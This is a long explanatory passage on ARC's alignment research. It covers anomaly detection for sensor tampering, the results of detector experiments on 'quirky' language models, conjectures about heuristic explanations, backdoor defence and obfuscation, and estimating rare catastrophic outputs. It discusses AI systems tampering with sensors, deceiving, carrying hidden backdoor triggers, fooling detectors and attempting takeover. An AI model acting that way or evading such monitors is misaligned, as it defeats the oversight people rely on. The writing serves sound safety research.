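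Filan also raised the case of a capable AI that wants both sensors to show a diamond. Its intention is a common cause of both readings, just as the diamond normally is. Xu replied that an intention doesn't guarantee success, so an explanation must also describe how the AI manipulated each sensor, though he was not sure how accurate this answer was. ARC's version allows for a single tamperer who affects both sensors, because a sub-explanation can include the effect on each sensor and still leave out the resulting correlation. This assumes the explanation lists the correlation as a separate item, as cumulant propagation does. ARC mostly set the idea aside until it knew more about how explanations work.

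The definition would also depend on a particular set of sensors. If somebody added a sixth camera, Xu expected the AI to ignore it by default. People would have to use the five old cameras to collect new trusted data that included the sixth. This seems workable when upgrades are gradual, but not if somebody replaces every camera at once.

Xu thought that most likely none of this would work. But if ARC was right about the basic ideas, he expected the approach to be able to handle new situations as well as familiar ones.

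### Modelling the activations instead

Without a formal definition of an explanation, researchers can use a simpler substitute called activation modelling. They describe which activations are normal and flag inputs that don't fit:

1. Run the model on trusted inputs and record its activations.
2. Fit a probability distribution to them, such as a Gaussian with the same means and covariances.
3. Calculate how improbable the activations on a new input are under this distribution.
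4. Flag the input if they are too improbable.

For a Gaussian, the usual score is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the activations are from their average while allowing for their normal variation and correlations. Suppose two activations a and b each have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The squared distance is then

(a² − 1.8ab + b²)/0.19.

If both activations are 1.5, this is about 2.4, which is unremarkable. If a is 1.5 and b is −1.5, it is 45. Neither activation is unusual by itself, but the second input breaks the normal relationship between them. As in the test with sub-explanations, we list the regularities that hold on trusted data and look for inputs that violate them.

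The small network shows how the two methods differ. Suppose it has a third activation, h₃ = ReLU(−x₂), which does not affect the output. On trusted inputs h₃ is always 0. On the input (−1, −1) it is 1, so an activation model flags the input as anomalous. But h₁, h₂ and the output are all 0, as they are on the trusted input (−1, +1).

An activation model can also miss a real change. On the trusted inputs, h₁ is either 0 or 2, with an average of 1. A Gaussian model assigns its highest density to 1, although h₁ never takes that value on these inputs. A more flexible distribution would fix this, but it would still give h₃ as much importance as h₁.

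The underlying problem is that fitting a distribution to observed activations is inductive, since the fit doesn't show how the weights turn activations into the output. Like causal scrubbing, the method can't distinguish between features that always occur together on trusted inputs. It may still detect many anomalies, but without establishing that the usual explanation fails.

We could make activation modelling more deductive by working out each layer's distribution from the previous layer and the weights, as covariance propagation does for a circuit. But a simple distribution loses information from one layer to the next. Suppose one layer passes on its input x together with h(x), a bit computed by scrambling x, and the next layer recalculates h(x) and outputs 1 if the two bits match, which they always do. An activation model that can't represent the scrambling treats the bits as independent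 and gives a match a probability of only one half. Avoiding this error would require a joint description of both layers, and there is no general method for deriving one from the weights.

### Experiments with quirky language models

In December 2023, the research group EleutherAI published a way to test such detectors on language models. It trained models to answer questions as accurately as possible when the prompt began with "Alice:", and to use an unreliable rule of thumb when it began with "Bob:". Bob's answers are sometimes right, so an output alone doesn't always show which method the model used. A detector has to tell the two methods apart without seeing any examples labelled as Bob's.

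A later study from the group, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for “Quirky” Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025), found a weakness in this set-up. Every trusted prompt contained the name Alice, so a detector could do well just by checking whether the name was missing. The study replaced the two names with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like ones. The trusted data contained only easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, and the test used hard questions with twelve other names of each kind. A good detector therefore had to accept unfamiliar names and harder questions while flagging the faulty method.

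They tested the language models Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on 12 kinds of question, including arithmetic, capital cities, city populations and the sentiment of a text. They left out combinations where a model had not learned to treat the two groups of names differently.

Johnston and colleagues scored detectors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen Bob example gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen Alice example. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The table shows averages across datasets for detectors that could also use the test examples without their labels.

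| Model | Detector | All examples | Alice and Bob agree | Alice and Bob disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Quantum entropy | 0.791 | 0.806 | 0.766 |
| Mistral 7B | Quantum entropy | 0.936 | 0.926 | 0.964 |
| Mistral 7B | Likelihood ratio | 0.828 | 0.846 | 0.800 |
| Mistral 7B | Gaussian mixture | 0.778 | 0.801 | 0.744 |

All four results come from activations. The quantum entropy detector rescales them by their covariance on the trusted data, then combines the distance from the trusted average with the distance along the direction in which the test data vary most. The likelihood ratio compares a Gaussian fitted to the trusted data with one fitted to the test data. The Gaussian mixture repeatedly refines two such Gaussians.

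The column where Alice and Bob agree is the most relevant here, because the output is the same and only the method differs. A score of 0.926 shows that activations can carry a strong signal of this difference. But the model still has to recognise which group a name belongs to, and a detector could pick up that distinction rather than the faulty method itself.

Results varied widely between tasks, and detectors generally did better on arithmetic than on other questions. For Llama, the average score on every non-arithmetic dataset was below 0.8, and many were close to chance. Anomalies were usually easier to detect when the model's behaviour differed more between the two groups. Using many names also made detection harder. With Mistral's activations and the Mahalanobis distance, it lowered the score or left it unchanged on every dataset except modular addition (addition that wraps around, as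 on a clock).

Some of the poor results may be due to the datasets. For questions about populations, all of the easier Alice examples outside the trusted set had the answer "true", and none of those in the test did. The science questions had a similar imbalance. Johnston and colleagues kept both datasets to see how detectors performed under such a shift, although they had not intended the shift to be so extreme.

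They also tried detectors that had access only to the trusted data, which is closer to catching a serious failure the first time it happens. These detectors did modestly worse on average. The features tested included activations and estimates of how much each part of the network affected the answer. The estimates address one objection to modelling activations alone, but they didn't produce a detector that worked on every dataset. Datasets that were easy for one method were typically easy for the others too.

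Even the best average AUROC, 0.936, would be too low for detecting a rare and dangerous event. If the anomaly scores for Alice and Bob were normally distributed with the same spread, a threshold that caught 90% of Bob examples would also flag about 19% of Alice examples. Johnston and colleagues conclude that these methods may be useful when little is at stake, but high-stakes uses probably need better detectors and better ways to evaluate them.

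None of the detectors in the experiments derives the model's behaviour from its weights, so the experiments test activation modelling and related statistics rather than ARC's criterion. ARC suggested other tests where the two mechanisms are easier to specify. In one, a model predicts the readings of two sensors on a 100 × 100 Game of Life grid. On the trusted data, the second sensor always comes on 200 steps after the first because a single glider, a small pattern that moves diagonally, travels from one to the other. The detector has to flag cases where two separate gliders happen to produce the same timing. ARC also suggested planting a backdoor, which makes a model behave differently when its input contains a hidden trigger, and checking whether a detector recognises inputs with the trigger.

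### Which differences matter to people?

Even a perfect detector of new mechanisms would flag nanobots that protect a diamond as well as nanobots that steal it. In August 2026, a commenter on *Returning to ARC* argued that this reflects a more basic problem than finding good explanations. The weights determine what a model computes, but we can group its internal states in infinitely many ways, and nothing about the computation determines which grouping matters to people.

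The commenter's example is an employee who departs from a manager's instructions. To judge whether the employee did what the manager wanted, we need to know the purpose of the request, whether the manager was mistaken, how the decision affected others and whether there was time to ask, and most of this lies outside the employee's head. Similarly, following an instruction literally could be helpful in one situation and negligent in another, even if the model's computation is the same. The commenter accepts that mechanistic explanations could give strong assurance about narrower properties, such as whether a system accessed forbidden data or took an irreversible action without confirmation, but someone has to specify those properties first.

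Elsewhere in the discussion, Christiano describes an approach that bears on this objection, though he wasn't replying to it. An estimator would give a chess program a lower probability of winning in games where the program doesn't try to win, because trying is part of the mechanism that makes winning likely. But it would never report that the program isn't trying. Similarly, it would never report that a model is trying to take over, but we could ask for the probability that "something would look horribly wrong if I investigated this incident". That probability should rise sharply when the model begins an attempt to take over.

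This answers part of the objection. The people who would investigate judge what is good or bad, so the estimator doesn't have to find a fact in the weights that separates the two. They don't have to define every harm in advance, but they must be able to recognise one when they see the evidence. The approach helps less in the employee example, because people might still disagree about what the manager wanted even if an investigation uncovered every fact.

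Christiano concedes a more direct limit in the discussion of *Returning to ARC*. The probability won't rise if the model can take over in a way that even an investigation wouldn't detect. We could instead ask what people would find if they shut down all AI systems and investigated thoroughly at the most damning moment. He thinks answers to such questions would give us most of what we need, but calls the approach "far from bulletproof". For the remaining cases, we would have to ask about the causes of what we observe, for example by defining the presence of a diamond as whatever normally causes certain patterns in the sensors. He has some ideas about why this should work, but says they are far from a complete account.

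## Whether explanations exist and can be found

To check whether an output came about for the usual reason, we first need an explanation of the usual behaviour. ARC's plan therefore depends on two claims. The first is that every surprising behaviour of a neural network has an explanation in the form of a heuristic argument. The second is that finding this explanation takes not much more computation than training the network did. The first claim could be true and the second false, because an explanation could exist but be impractical to find.

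### The no-coincidence principle

Mathematicians believe that all ten digits are equally common in π, although nobody has proved it. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) uses the mathematician Timothy Gowers's explanation of this belief. It would be an outrageous coincidence if 11% of the digits were 3s, and we see no sign of anything that could cause it. Gowers proposes that every apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. The reason may be a heuristic argument instead of a proof.

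Chebyshev's bias is a regularity that people noticed long before they could explain it. Every prime above 2 leaves a remainder of 1 or 3 when divided by 4. The ratio of the two counts tends to 1, but Pafnuty Chebyshev noticed in 1853 that the primes below a given number usually include more with remainder 3. Below a million, 39,322 primes have remainder 3 and 39,175 have remainder 1.

Mathematicians later found the reason. The count splits almost evenly between the two remainders if it also includes the square of each prime, with a weight of one half. The square of an odd number always leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4, so the primes themselves tend to leave remainder 3 more often. The 167 odd primes below 1,000 have squares below a million, so the lead below a million should typically be about half of 167, or 84, with fluctuations of a similar size. The actual lead is 147. Mathematicians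 have fully proved this explanation only by assuming strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

Christiano and colleagues go further than Gowers and conjecture that every true mathematical sentence has a deductive heuristic argument for its plausibility. When a heuristic estimate fails badly, they take it as a sign that they have overlooked an argument. In their problem about points joined by one-way links, for example, they had overlooked that the same link could be drawn twice. But if every failure counts as a sign of an overlooked argument, no single failure can refute the conjecture.

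A harder case is the Hadamard conjecture, which David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, discusses in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. A Hadamard matrix is a square table of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. The conjecture is that one exists for every size divisible by 4. If we presume that pairs of rows are independent, the 20 × 20 case looks hopeless:

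- There are 2⁴⁰⁰ possible tables.
- Two random rows agree in exactly ten positions with probability 17.6%, and there are 190 pairs of rows.
- The expected number of Hadamard matrices is therefore 2⁴⁰⁰ × 0.176¹⁹⁰, or about 2⁻⁷⁶.

Yet mathematicians can construct one from the remainders left when square numbers are divided by 19. Similar constructions cover many other sizes, but Matolcsi and his colleagues could not find a simple argument that covers them all. Matolcsi says ARC is now more or less committed to believing that the conjecture is either false or has a simple explanation nobody has found, and he calls this an awkward foundation for an alignment agenda.

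### A conjecture about reversible circuits

Gowers's principle is too informal to prove or refute, so ARC looked for an exact version in the restricted setting of reversible circuits. Every gate in a reversible circuit is a one-to-one function, so different inputs always give different outputs. Let C be a reversible circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits. C has property P if no input that ends in n zeros gives an output that also ends in n zeros. For example, a circuit that flips every bit has property P because it turns the final n zeros into ones.

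The Alignment Research Center conjectures that there is a verifier V, running in polynomial time, that takes a reversible circuit C and an advice string π and meets two conditions:

- For every C that has property P, there is a π, of length polynomial in the size of C, such that V(C, π) = 1.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits C, no such π exists.

ARC suggests building a random circuit from n² layers of n gates each. Each gate has three inputs and three outputs and is equally likely to be any of the 8! = 40,320 one-to-one functions on three bits. The wires between layers are assigned at random. ARC expects other distributions to work too if the circuits are deep enough to mix their inputs well.

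Property P counts as an outrageous coincidence because it is so unlikely by chance. Suppose that a random reversible circuit behaves like a completely random one-to-one function, which many cryptographers conjecture for deep enough circuits. The chance of P then follows in three steps:

1. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, since the other 2n bits are free.
2. For each of them, the output ends in n zeros with probability 2⁻ⁿ.
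3. If these events are approximately independent, none of them happens with probability (1 − 2⁻ⁿ) raised to the power 2²ⁿ, which is about e to the power −2ⁿ.

For n = 20, we would expect about a million of these inputs to give such an output. The chance that none does is about 1 in 2^1,513,000. ARC's recipe can produce at most about 2^231,000 different circuits of this size, counting every choice of gates and wiring, so we would not expect even one of them to have property P by chance. Some circuits do have P, such as the one that flips every bit. ARC infers that each such circuit must have some special structure, and conjectures that a short advice string can always describe it.

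### A weaker kind of soundness

A proof verifier is sound if it never accepts a false statement, but V may accept a circuit without property P, as long as this is rare among random circuits. ARC gives the example of a circuit that leaves the first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n bits without any visible pattern. Only the 2ⁿ settings of the middle bits now matter, and each has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of giving an output that ends in n zeros. We expect one such output on average, and the probability that there is none is 1/e, or about 37%.

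V has to accept every circuit of this kind that has P. Nothing else distinguishes these circuits, so the fact that they leave the first n bits unchanged has to be enough for V to accept them. V will then also accept many similar circuits that lack P. This is a reasonable standard for a heuristic argument, which shows that P could easily be true but doesn't prove it.

The weaker standard also separates the conjecture from a well-known problem in computer science. One bad input is enough to show that a circuit lacks P, but showing that it has P may require ruling out 2²ⁿ inputs. The Alignment Research Center proves that this is at least as hard as showing that an ordinary circuit A never outputs 1:

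1. Build a reversible circuit that takes three blocks of n bits, x, y and z.
2. If A(x) = 1, it leaves everything unchanged. If A(x) = 0, it flips every bit of z.
3. When z starts as all zeros, it ends as all zeros only if A(x) = 1. So the new circuit has P exactly when A never outputs 1. (ARC's own note states the reverse, but its construction gives this result.)

If V had to reject every circuit without P, instead of 99% of random circuits, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. Every circuit that never outputs 1 would then have a short, quickly checkable proof of this. Most complexity theorists think NP = coNP is false, and so does ARC. V's actual task is easier because it can accept a circuit if the advice describes any departure from randomness that could lead to P, such as an unusual mixture of gates.

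### Attempts to refute or support it

ARC first stated the conjecture for ordinary circuits that always output 1. That version failed because V could run the circuit on a few random inputs, without any advice. Many natural kinds of deep random circuits also output the same bit on almost every input, so always outputting 1 is not surprising. ARC then tried circuits with 2n input bits and n output bits that never output all zeros. Sampling no longer helps, because a circuit could output all zeros so rarely that no feasible number of samples would show it. But the problem with deep random circuits remained, so ARC moved to reversible circuits.

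A version of the no-coincidence principle about triangles turned out to be true. It concerns random graphs with three groups of 10,000 points, where each pair of points from different groups is linked with probability 1%. These graphs have about 3 million links and average a million triangles. Most have within a few thousand triangles of that average, so one with well over 10 million would be an outrageous coincidence. According to a comment on *A computational no-coincidence principle*, a verifier with suitable advice can recognise all sufficiently large graphs with such an excess of triangles, in time proportional to the number of links, while accepting almost no random graphs. Dmitry Vaintrob and Aryan Bhatt extended the result to other polygons and to permanents. ARC concluded that these settings were too simple to test the principle properly.

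Direct evidence about reversible circuits is limited. Neyman reports that ARC randomly sampled small circuits with property P, and that each had an obvious structure that made P true. But small circuits have little room for complicated structure. He says the case for large ones rests mainly on Gowers's intuition.

One commenter doubted the intuition itself, arguing that most mathematical truths are arbitrary, such as the fact that a certain simple program never stops, and that the principle only seems right because mathematicians choose to study unusually orderly objects. Hilton replied that the principle requires an explanation only when a coincidence is too unlikely to occur anywhere among the cases we could have described. For example, ten bits can specify about a thousand possibilities, so if each has a 1% chance of being true, we should expect about ten to be true for no reason. His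 reply answers the objection about ordinary coincidences, but it doesn't show that more extreme ones always have a reason.

*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that, under an extra assumption, the conjecture implies a stronger version of itself. The stronger version replaces the 99% with any share short of the maximum possible, although the advice and running time may grow exponentially as the allowed error shrinks. The assumption is roughly that converting one hard problem into another doesn't concentrate the results on the circuits where V makes mistakes. The post's author leans towards thinking the conjecture false. Hilton also found the stronger version plausible, so the result would not make him much less confident in the original.

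The conjecture may never be proved or refuted. If NP = coNP, the conjecture is true, so a refutation would prove that NP and coNP are different, which nobody has done. ARC suspects that the conjecture can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics even if it is true, because those axioms can't rule out that some circuit has P by pure chance. In the informal notes *refuting NCP*, awestover tried several possible counterexamples but didn't refute the conjecture. ARC has said that many theoretical computer scientists think it is false.

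Even if the conjecture is true, it may tell us little about neural networks. ARC acknowledges that V might accept advice that has no natural interpretation as an explanation. Property P is also an exact fact about all inputs of a certain form, while a network's behaviour is usually an average, which sampling can estimate. ARC's later matching sampling principle applies directly to averages.

### Learning an explanation alongside the model

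A short explanation can still be hard to find. A password is short too, and somebody who is told it can check it immediately, but guessing it may take longer than the age of the universe. ARC thinks explanations of trained networks are different because training has already done a search of comparable difficulty. The argument depends on how the search works:

1. If someone found a model of N bits by trying random possibilities, the search took up to about 2ᴺ attempts. An explanation of at most N bits takes no more attempts to find.
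2. If the model improved through a series of small random changes, we can update the explanation after each one. This is affordable if the change to the explanation is never larger than the change to the model.
3. Real networks learn by gradient descent, which calculates how to adjust all the weights at once. This is harder to analyse, but ARC finds it plausible that the argument for small changes carries over.

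All three steps assume that the explanation is no larger than the model. This assumption fails in the Game of Life, where a regularity might depend on a pattern of 250 cells, even though the game's rule is shorter than a description of that pattern.

ARC answers that such a pattern matters only if it appears. In a random starting grid where each cell is on half the time, a given pattern of 250 cells appears at a given place with probability 2⁻²⁵⁰, so the grid would need around 2²⁵⁰ cells for us to expect to see it once. Anyone with enough compute to simulate that grid could also try 2²⁵⁰ random patterns.

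Gliders illustrate this with smaller numbers. A glider has five live cells in a 3 × 3 square, and it can appear in 16 forms, given its four directions and four stages of movement. With a ring of empty cells around it, it covers 25 cells, so a random patch of that size contains a glider with probability 16/2²⁵, or about one in two million. A starting grid of ten million cells will contain about five, and more emerge as other patterns collide. A program that tested random patches would discover gliders about as easily as the simulation produces them.

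This covers only structure that arises by chance while the model runs. The structure in a trained network's weights comes from training, so the argument about small changes has to cover it. That argument depends on the claim that explaining each improvement is no harder than making it. In 2022 ARC had neither a strong argument for this claim nor a clear counterexample.

### Telling two mechanisms apart

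For the camera problem, we might not need a full explanation if a program could tell normal predictions of a face from those caused by tampering. ARC uses "tractability of discrimination" for the claim that we can efficiently find such a program. If this claim is false, we could not train a detector even with perfect labels for every past case of tampering, and it would no longer make sense to say that the model "knows" about the tampering.

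ARC's test case is whether a program could mechanically turn a test for probable primes into a probabilistic test for primes. The Fermat test is an example of the first kind. If p is prime and a is not a multiple of p, then aᵖ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p. To test a number n, we choose several values of a and check whether aⁿ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n, a check that most composite numbers soon fail.

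A few composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers, pass the Fermat test for every a that shares no factor with them. The smallest is 561 = 3 × 11 × 17. Only 43 are below a million, compared with 78,498 primes. A number can therefore pass the test through two mechanisms, one of them very rare, just as a face can appear on screen because of a person or because of tampering.

The Miller–Rabin test separates them by looking at intermediate steps of the same calculation. For n = 561 and a = 2, we can reach 2⁵⁶⁰ by calculating 2³⁵ and squaring it four times. The remainders on division by 561 are

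263, 166, 67, 1, 1.

The last number is 1, so 561 passes the Fermat test. But 67² leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 561, and for a prime n only numbers equivalent to 1 or −1 have squares that do this, so 561 is composite. For any odd composite number, at most a quarter of the choices of a fail to reveal that it is composite. We can therefore make the chance of an error as small as we like by repeating the test with random choices of a.

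Mathematicians needed number theory to find this distinction. ARC wants to know whether a general method could find it from the Fermat test alone, without being given a definition of a prime. A success would be one example of a method that distinguishes mechanisms by how they produce the same result. The example also shows that the intermediate steps can contain the necessary information long before anyone knows where to find it.

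### Backdoors that a defender can or cannot detect

Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte and Xu (2024) study a formal version of this problem in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. An attacker plants a backdoor in a function, and a defender has to notice when an input triggers it:

1. The attacker chooses an original function f from some class of functions, and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance selects a trigger x* from this distribution.
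3. The attacker chooses a second function f* from the class that gives a different answer on x*, but differs from f on at most a small share ε of inputs.
4. The defender tries to detect the trigger when it comes up for evaluation.

The class is defendable if the defender succeeds with high enough probability. The random trigger in step 2 makes defence possible. If attackers could choose the trigger, they could pick an input where f already behaves strangely.

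With unlimited computing power, whether defence is possible depends essentially on the VC dimension of the class, which is the largest number of inputs on which its functions can produce every possible combination of outputs. Defence is possible if ε is small compared with 1 divided by this number. The VC dimension also determines whether someone can learn functions in the class from examples.

Functions that can be learned efficiently can also be defended efficiently. The defender runs the suspicious function on random inputs and trains a new function on the results. If ε is small enough, the backdoor almost certainly doesn't change any of these results, so the new function imitates the original function, which has no backdoor. The new function will probably give the original answer on the trigger, where the suspicious function gives a different one, so the defender can detect the backdoor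 by comparing the two.

Decision trees show that defending against backdoors can be easier than learning. A decision tree reads one input bit at a time until it reaches an answer. Suppose that inputs are uniformly random, each tree has at most 1,000 endpoints, and f and the backdoored tree f* differ on at most one input in a trillion. On more than 98% of inputs, f reads at most 15 bits. Suppose the trigger is one of these inputs. If f* read at most 24 bits on it, the two trees would disagree on every input that matched the trigger on those bits. There are at most 39 of them, so more than one input in a trillion would match. Therefore f* must read at least 25 bits on the trigger, which it does on fewer than one ordinary input in 30,000. The defender can flag inputs on which the tree reads that many bits, although nobody knows an efficient way to learn all such trees from examples.

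If circuits can be obfuscated so that any two with identical outputs are infeasible to tell apart, then no efficient backdoor defence exists for general circuits of polynomial size. The attacker can then hide the backdoor so well that the defender can't feasibly tell the trigger from an ordinary input. Because neural networks can implement such circuits, we should not expect one efficient method to detect every backdoor in every network.

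This result doesn't rule out ARC's plan. The attacker deliberately hides the backdoor, whereas gradient descent isn't designed to hide anything. The defender also receives only the finished function, while ARC wants to build its explanation during training. But nobody has shown that training never produces structure that is equally hard to recognise, and the result does rule out any argument for efficient detection that would apply to all circuits.

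### Facts that come from the world

Everything so far concerns formal objects, where the inputs follow a known rule. A language model learns from text that people wrote, and nobody can exactly describe the process that produced it. Matolcsi thinks this is where ARC's agenda is most likely to fail. A full answer to why GPT-2 continues "Barack" with "Obama" includes an American election and its causes. None of this history is in the weights, so in an explanation the pairing is a brute fact about the training data, which he calls an empirical regularity.

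Once we allow brute facts, we need a rule for which ones to allow. "The model behaves well whenever it is prompted to" is also a regularity in the data, but accepting it without further explanation would keep us from detecting a deceptive model, which would fit it too. Explaining too much is also a problem. A model may have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without learning any theory that connects them. If we score explanations higher for connecting the two, our search may use all its compute rediscovering Newton's theory of gravity before it reaches anything relevant to deception.

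A model's success can also depend on outside tools, such as a Python interpreter or the internet, and an explanation of its accuracy then has to include why those tools work. ARC answered that the explanation should contain as much information about the tools as the model does. Matolcsi never understood how to reconcile this with explaining the model's real success instead of what it believes about its success.

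Explanations that refer to goals raise a related problem. We expect food in a shop because competent employees have the job of stocking the shelves, even if we don't know how they do it. But the explanation that a competent AI has the goal of making the cameras show a diamond accounts for the picture equally well whether the AI guards the diamond or tampers with the cameras.

One way to avoid brute facts would be to make the question fully formal. A generative network that turns random numbers into realistic inputs would define an exact distribution, and a second network could define what counts as a catastrophe. How often the model causes a catastrophe would then be a purely mathematical question. In the discussion below *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, Matolcsi objects that this only moves the problem to the generative network, which learned from real data and whose behaviour also needs explaining.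 An ARC researcher who at first hoped to postpone the issue later agreed that no realistic alignment application can avoid it.

In its 2026 reply, ARC says it now aims to explain everything in a purely computational system. In 2025 it was prepared to treat the claim that a chess queen is worth nine pawns as a brute fact. It now thinks it should be possible to work out from the rules and the two players' programs how much losing a queen lowers the chance of winning, more accurately than by playing out many games. It allows brute facts only about the unknown source of the data.

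ARC would describe that source by learning a large collection of facts, chosen for simplicity and for how well they predict the data, and would then derive the model's behaviour from them. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" is simple because it takes few parameters to represent. The statement "the model M always behaves well" is about as complicated as M itself, so a preference for simple facts should exclude it. ARC expects the distinction between these two kinds of statement to be clearest for models that plan and reason, because they compute much of their behaviour from simpler facts.

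This is a better answer than a list of permitted exceptions, but it shifts much of the difficulty to learning the right facts. ARC concedes that it must still decide which facts about the data to model, and would like them to be roughly the ones the network has learned. It thinks it could test this quickly once it can explain networks in purely computational environments, but it can't do that yet. ARC also agrees with Matolcsi that explaining a model that leads other AI systems would leave us uncertain whether a system that model built was aligned.

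Matolcsi would be extremely impressed by a single method that explained several small networks trained on different algorithmic tasks, such as finding the second-largest number in a list. He puts the chance that the full agenda works at about 0%. When he worked at ARC, researchers there usually put it at 10–20%.

### Christiano's odds

In *Returning to ARC* (August 2026), Christiano considers it "very likely to be true" that computational phenomena, including the behaviour of large neural networks, have good explanations. A model with trillions of parameters is far more complicated than anything mathematicians have explained, but he thinks the difference is only one of scale. He says that people in mathematics and physics have eventually understood essentially every surprising result well enough for their predictions to roughly agree with experiments.

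He thinks there is less than a 50% chance that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. Mathematicians have reliably explained by hand the thousands of phenomena they discovered by hand, and he hopes that gradient descent can likewise be used to explain what it discovers. The mathematical record gives this hope some support, but mathematicians tend to study problems on which they can make progress, whereas training selects networks only for performance.

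Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. ARC can't yet fully explain even the simplest networks it studies. If the approach is going to fail, he sees a significant probability that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months. Both estimates are his personal judgement.

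## Beating random sampling as the test of an explanation

Christiano thinks ARC could find out within a year that its approach fails, because it is now making a specific, testable bet. Since 2025, ARC has judged an explanation by the estimate it produces, which should be at least as accurate as an average over random runs that uses the same amount of computation. The earlier goal was harder to test. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) describes ELK as making sense philosophically, but reports trouble imagining experiments on current models.

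The new goal also fits ARC's plan to train models to avoid catastrophic outputs. Suppose developers build a detector that labels each of a model's outputs as catastrophic (1) or not (0). They could search for inputs that make a catastrophic output more likely, then train the model to behave safely on those inputs. This requires estimating the probability of a catastrophic output, and sampling is very slow when that probability is small. A capable model might also fool the detector. ARC hopes to prevent this by training against outputs that look safe for an unusual reason, which would require a working test for mechanistic anomalies.

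### Why rare events are hard to sample

An average over N random runs has an expected squared error of V/N, where V is the variance of a single output. For an event with a small probability p, V is about p, so the typical error is about √(p/N), or 1/√(pN) as a share of p.

If p is one in a million, the event occurs once on average in a million runs, and there is a 37% chance that it doesn't occur at all. The typical error in the estimate is as large as p itself. Reducing the error to 10% of p takes 100 million runs, and reducing it to 1% takes 10 billion.

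Someone who runs nothing and guesses 0 has a squared error of p², or 10⁻¹².

| Runs | Chance of seeing the event | Squared error of sampling | Squared error of guessing 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹² |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻¹² |
| 100,000,000 | Almost 100% | 10⁻¹⁴ | 10⁻¹² |

For an event with probability p, guessing 0 is more accurate than sampling until the number of runs exceeds 1/p. An estimator that always returns 0 would therefore match sampling on every event too rare for the available runs, although it explains nothing. We can rule it out by requiring accuracy at every budget, since 0 fails once the budget is large enough, or by measuring error relative to the true probability, since a guess of 0 is then always 100% off. But 10¹⁸ runs are infeasible, so an estimator that only matched sampling would be useless in practice for an event with a probability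 of 10⁻¹⁸, and ARC needs estimates that are much better than sampling's.

ARC gives an example of how structure could help. Suppose the detector reports a catastrophe only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million, so the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs, while ARC says that about 3 million are enough if we estimate the three probabilities separately. This is optimistic, because with a million runs for each condition, there is only a 25% chance of seeing every condition hold at least once, and otherwise the estimate is 0. With 100 million runs each, the estimate would typically be within about 17% of the true value, and the total would still be less than a billionth of the runs that sampling needs.

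### The matching sampling principle

ARC calls its general conjecture the matching sampling principle. It uses the following notation:

- M is an architecture, such as an MLP of a certain size, and θ is one setting of its weights.
- x is the random input that we average over, and c is a context, a second input that stays fixed during each estimate.
- π is the advice, which is meant to explain the structure in θ.
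- ε sets both the budget and the required accuracy.

The principle is that for every architecture M there is an estimator G such that, for every θ, there is some advice π, at most a constant multiple of the length of θ, such that for every ε > 0:

1. G takes at most a constant multiple of the time needed to run the network 1/ε² times.
2. On average over random contexts, its squared error is no larger than that of sampling: E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² × E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))].
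3. G is mechanistic.

If ε is 0.01, for example, the estimator gets about as much time as 10,000 runs take and has to be as accurate as their average.

The order of the quantifiers matters. A single estimator has to work for all weights of an architecture, and the advice can depend on the weights but not on the context or the budget. ARC's first version had no context, so the advice could state the average output. A context of 100 bits gives 2¹⁰⁰ different averages, too many to list, so the advice has to describe something they have in common. The estimator only has to be accurate on average over contexts, because a particular context could be a complicated program that the advice doesn't cover.

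To see what advice might contain, consider ARC's example of a circuit with 100 input bits that outputs 1 on 49% of all inputs. A simple heuristic estimate is 50%, and sampling needs about 10,000 runs to detect the difference. Suppose the output depends on only the first ten bits, and the circuit outputs 1 on 49% of their 1,024 settings by chance. The advice then includes the fact that the other 90 bits don't matter, but not the 49%, because there is no reason for that number. The estimator has to check as many of the 1,024 settings as its compute allows and count the rest as 50/50. If we treat the outputs as coin flips, the expected squared errors are as follows.

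| Settings checked or inputs sampled | Sampling | Estimator with advice |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.0039 | 0.00023 |
| 512 | 0.00049 | 0.00012 |
| 1,024 | 0.00024 | 0 |

The advantage is smallest at 512, where the error is still four times lower. ARC expects many problems to have some range of budgets where structure helps only a little, so it asks only that an estimator match sampling in the general case. It hopes an estimator that matches sampling on every network will do far better on trained ones, because they have more structure.

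ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but it roughly means deductive. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) illustrates this with whole numbers up to 2³⁰. Each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and we want the average score. Suppose we factor 1,000 numbers and their scores add up to 20. Sampling gives an average of 20/1,000 = 0.02. For the mechanistic estimate, we presume that the scores are as unrelated as coin flips, so the numbers we haven't factored contribute 0 and the result is 20/2³⁰, or about 0.00000002. On that presumption, the typical error is about 0.03 for sampling and 0.00003 for the mechanistic estimate. The mechanistic estimator may still choose at random which numbers to factor. Nobody has proved that the scores are unrelated, but if they are related, ARC expects there to be an argument that someone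 could give the estimator as advice.

The principle also applies to more sophisticated kinds of sampling. Suppose a method for estimating a network's average output uses random numbers more efficiently. We can treat this method as an architecture, with the random numbers as its input. The principle then requires a mechanistic estimator that is about as fast and at least as accurate. Wu and colleagues state the conjecture for any estimation procedure, provided that the mechanistic estimator has access to the process that selected the weights.

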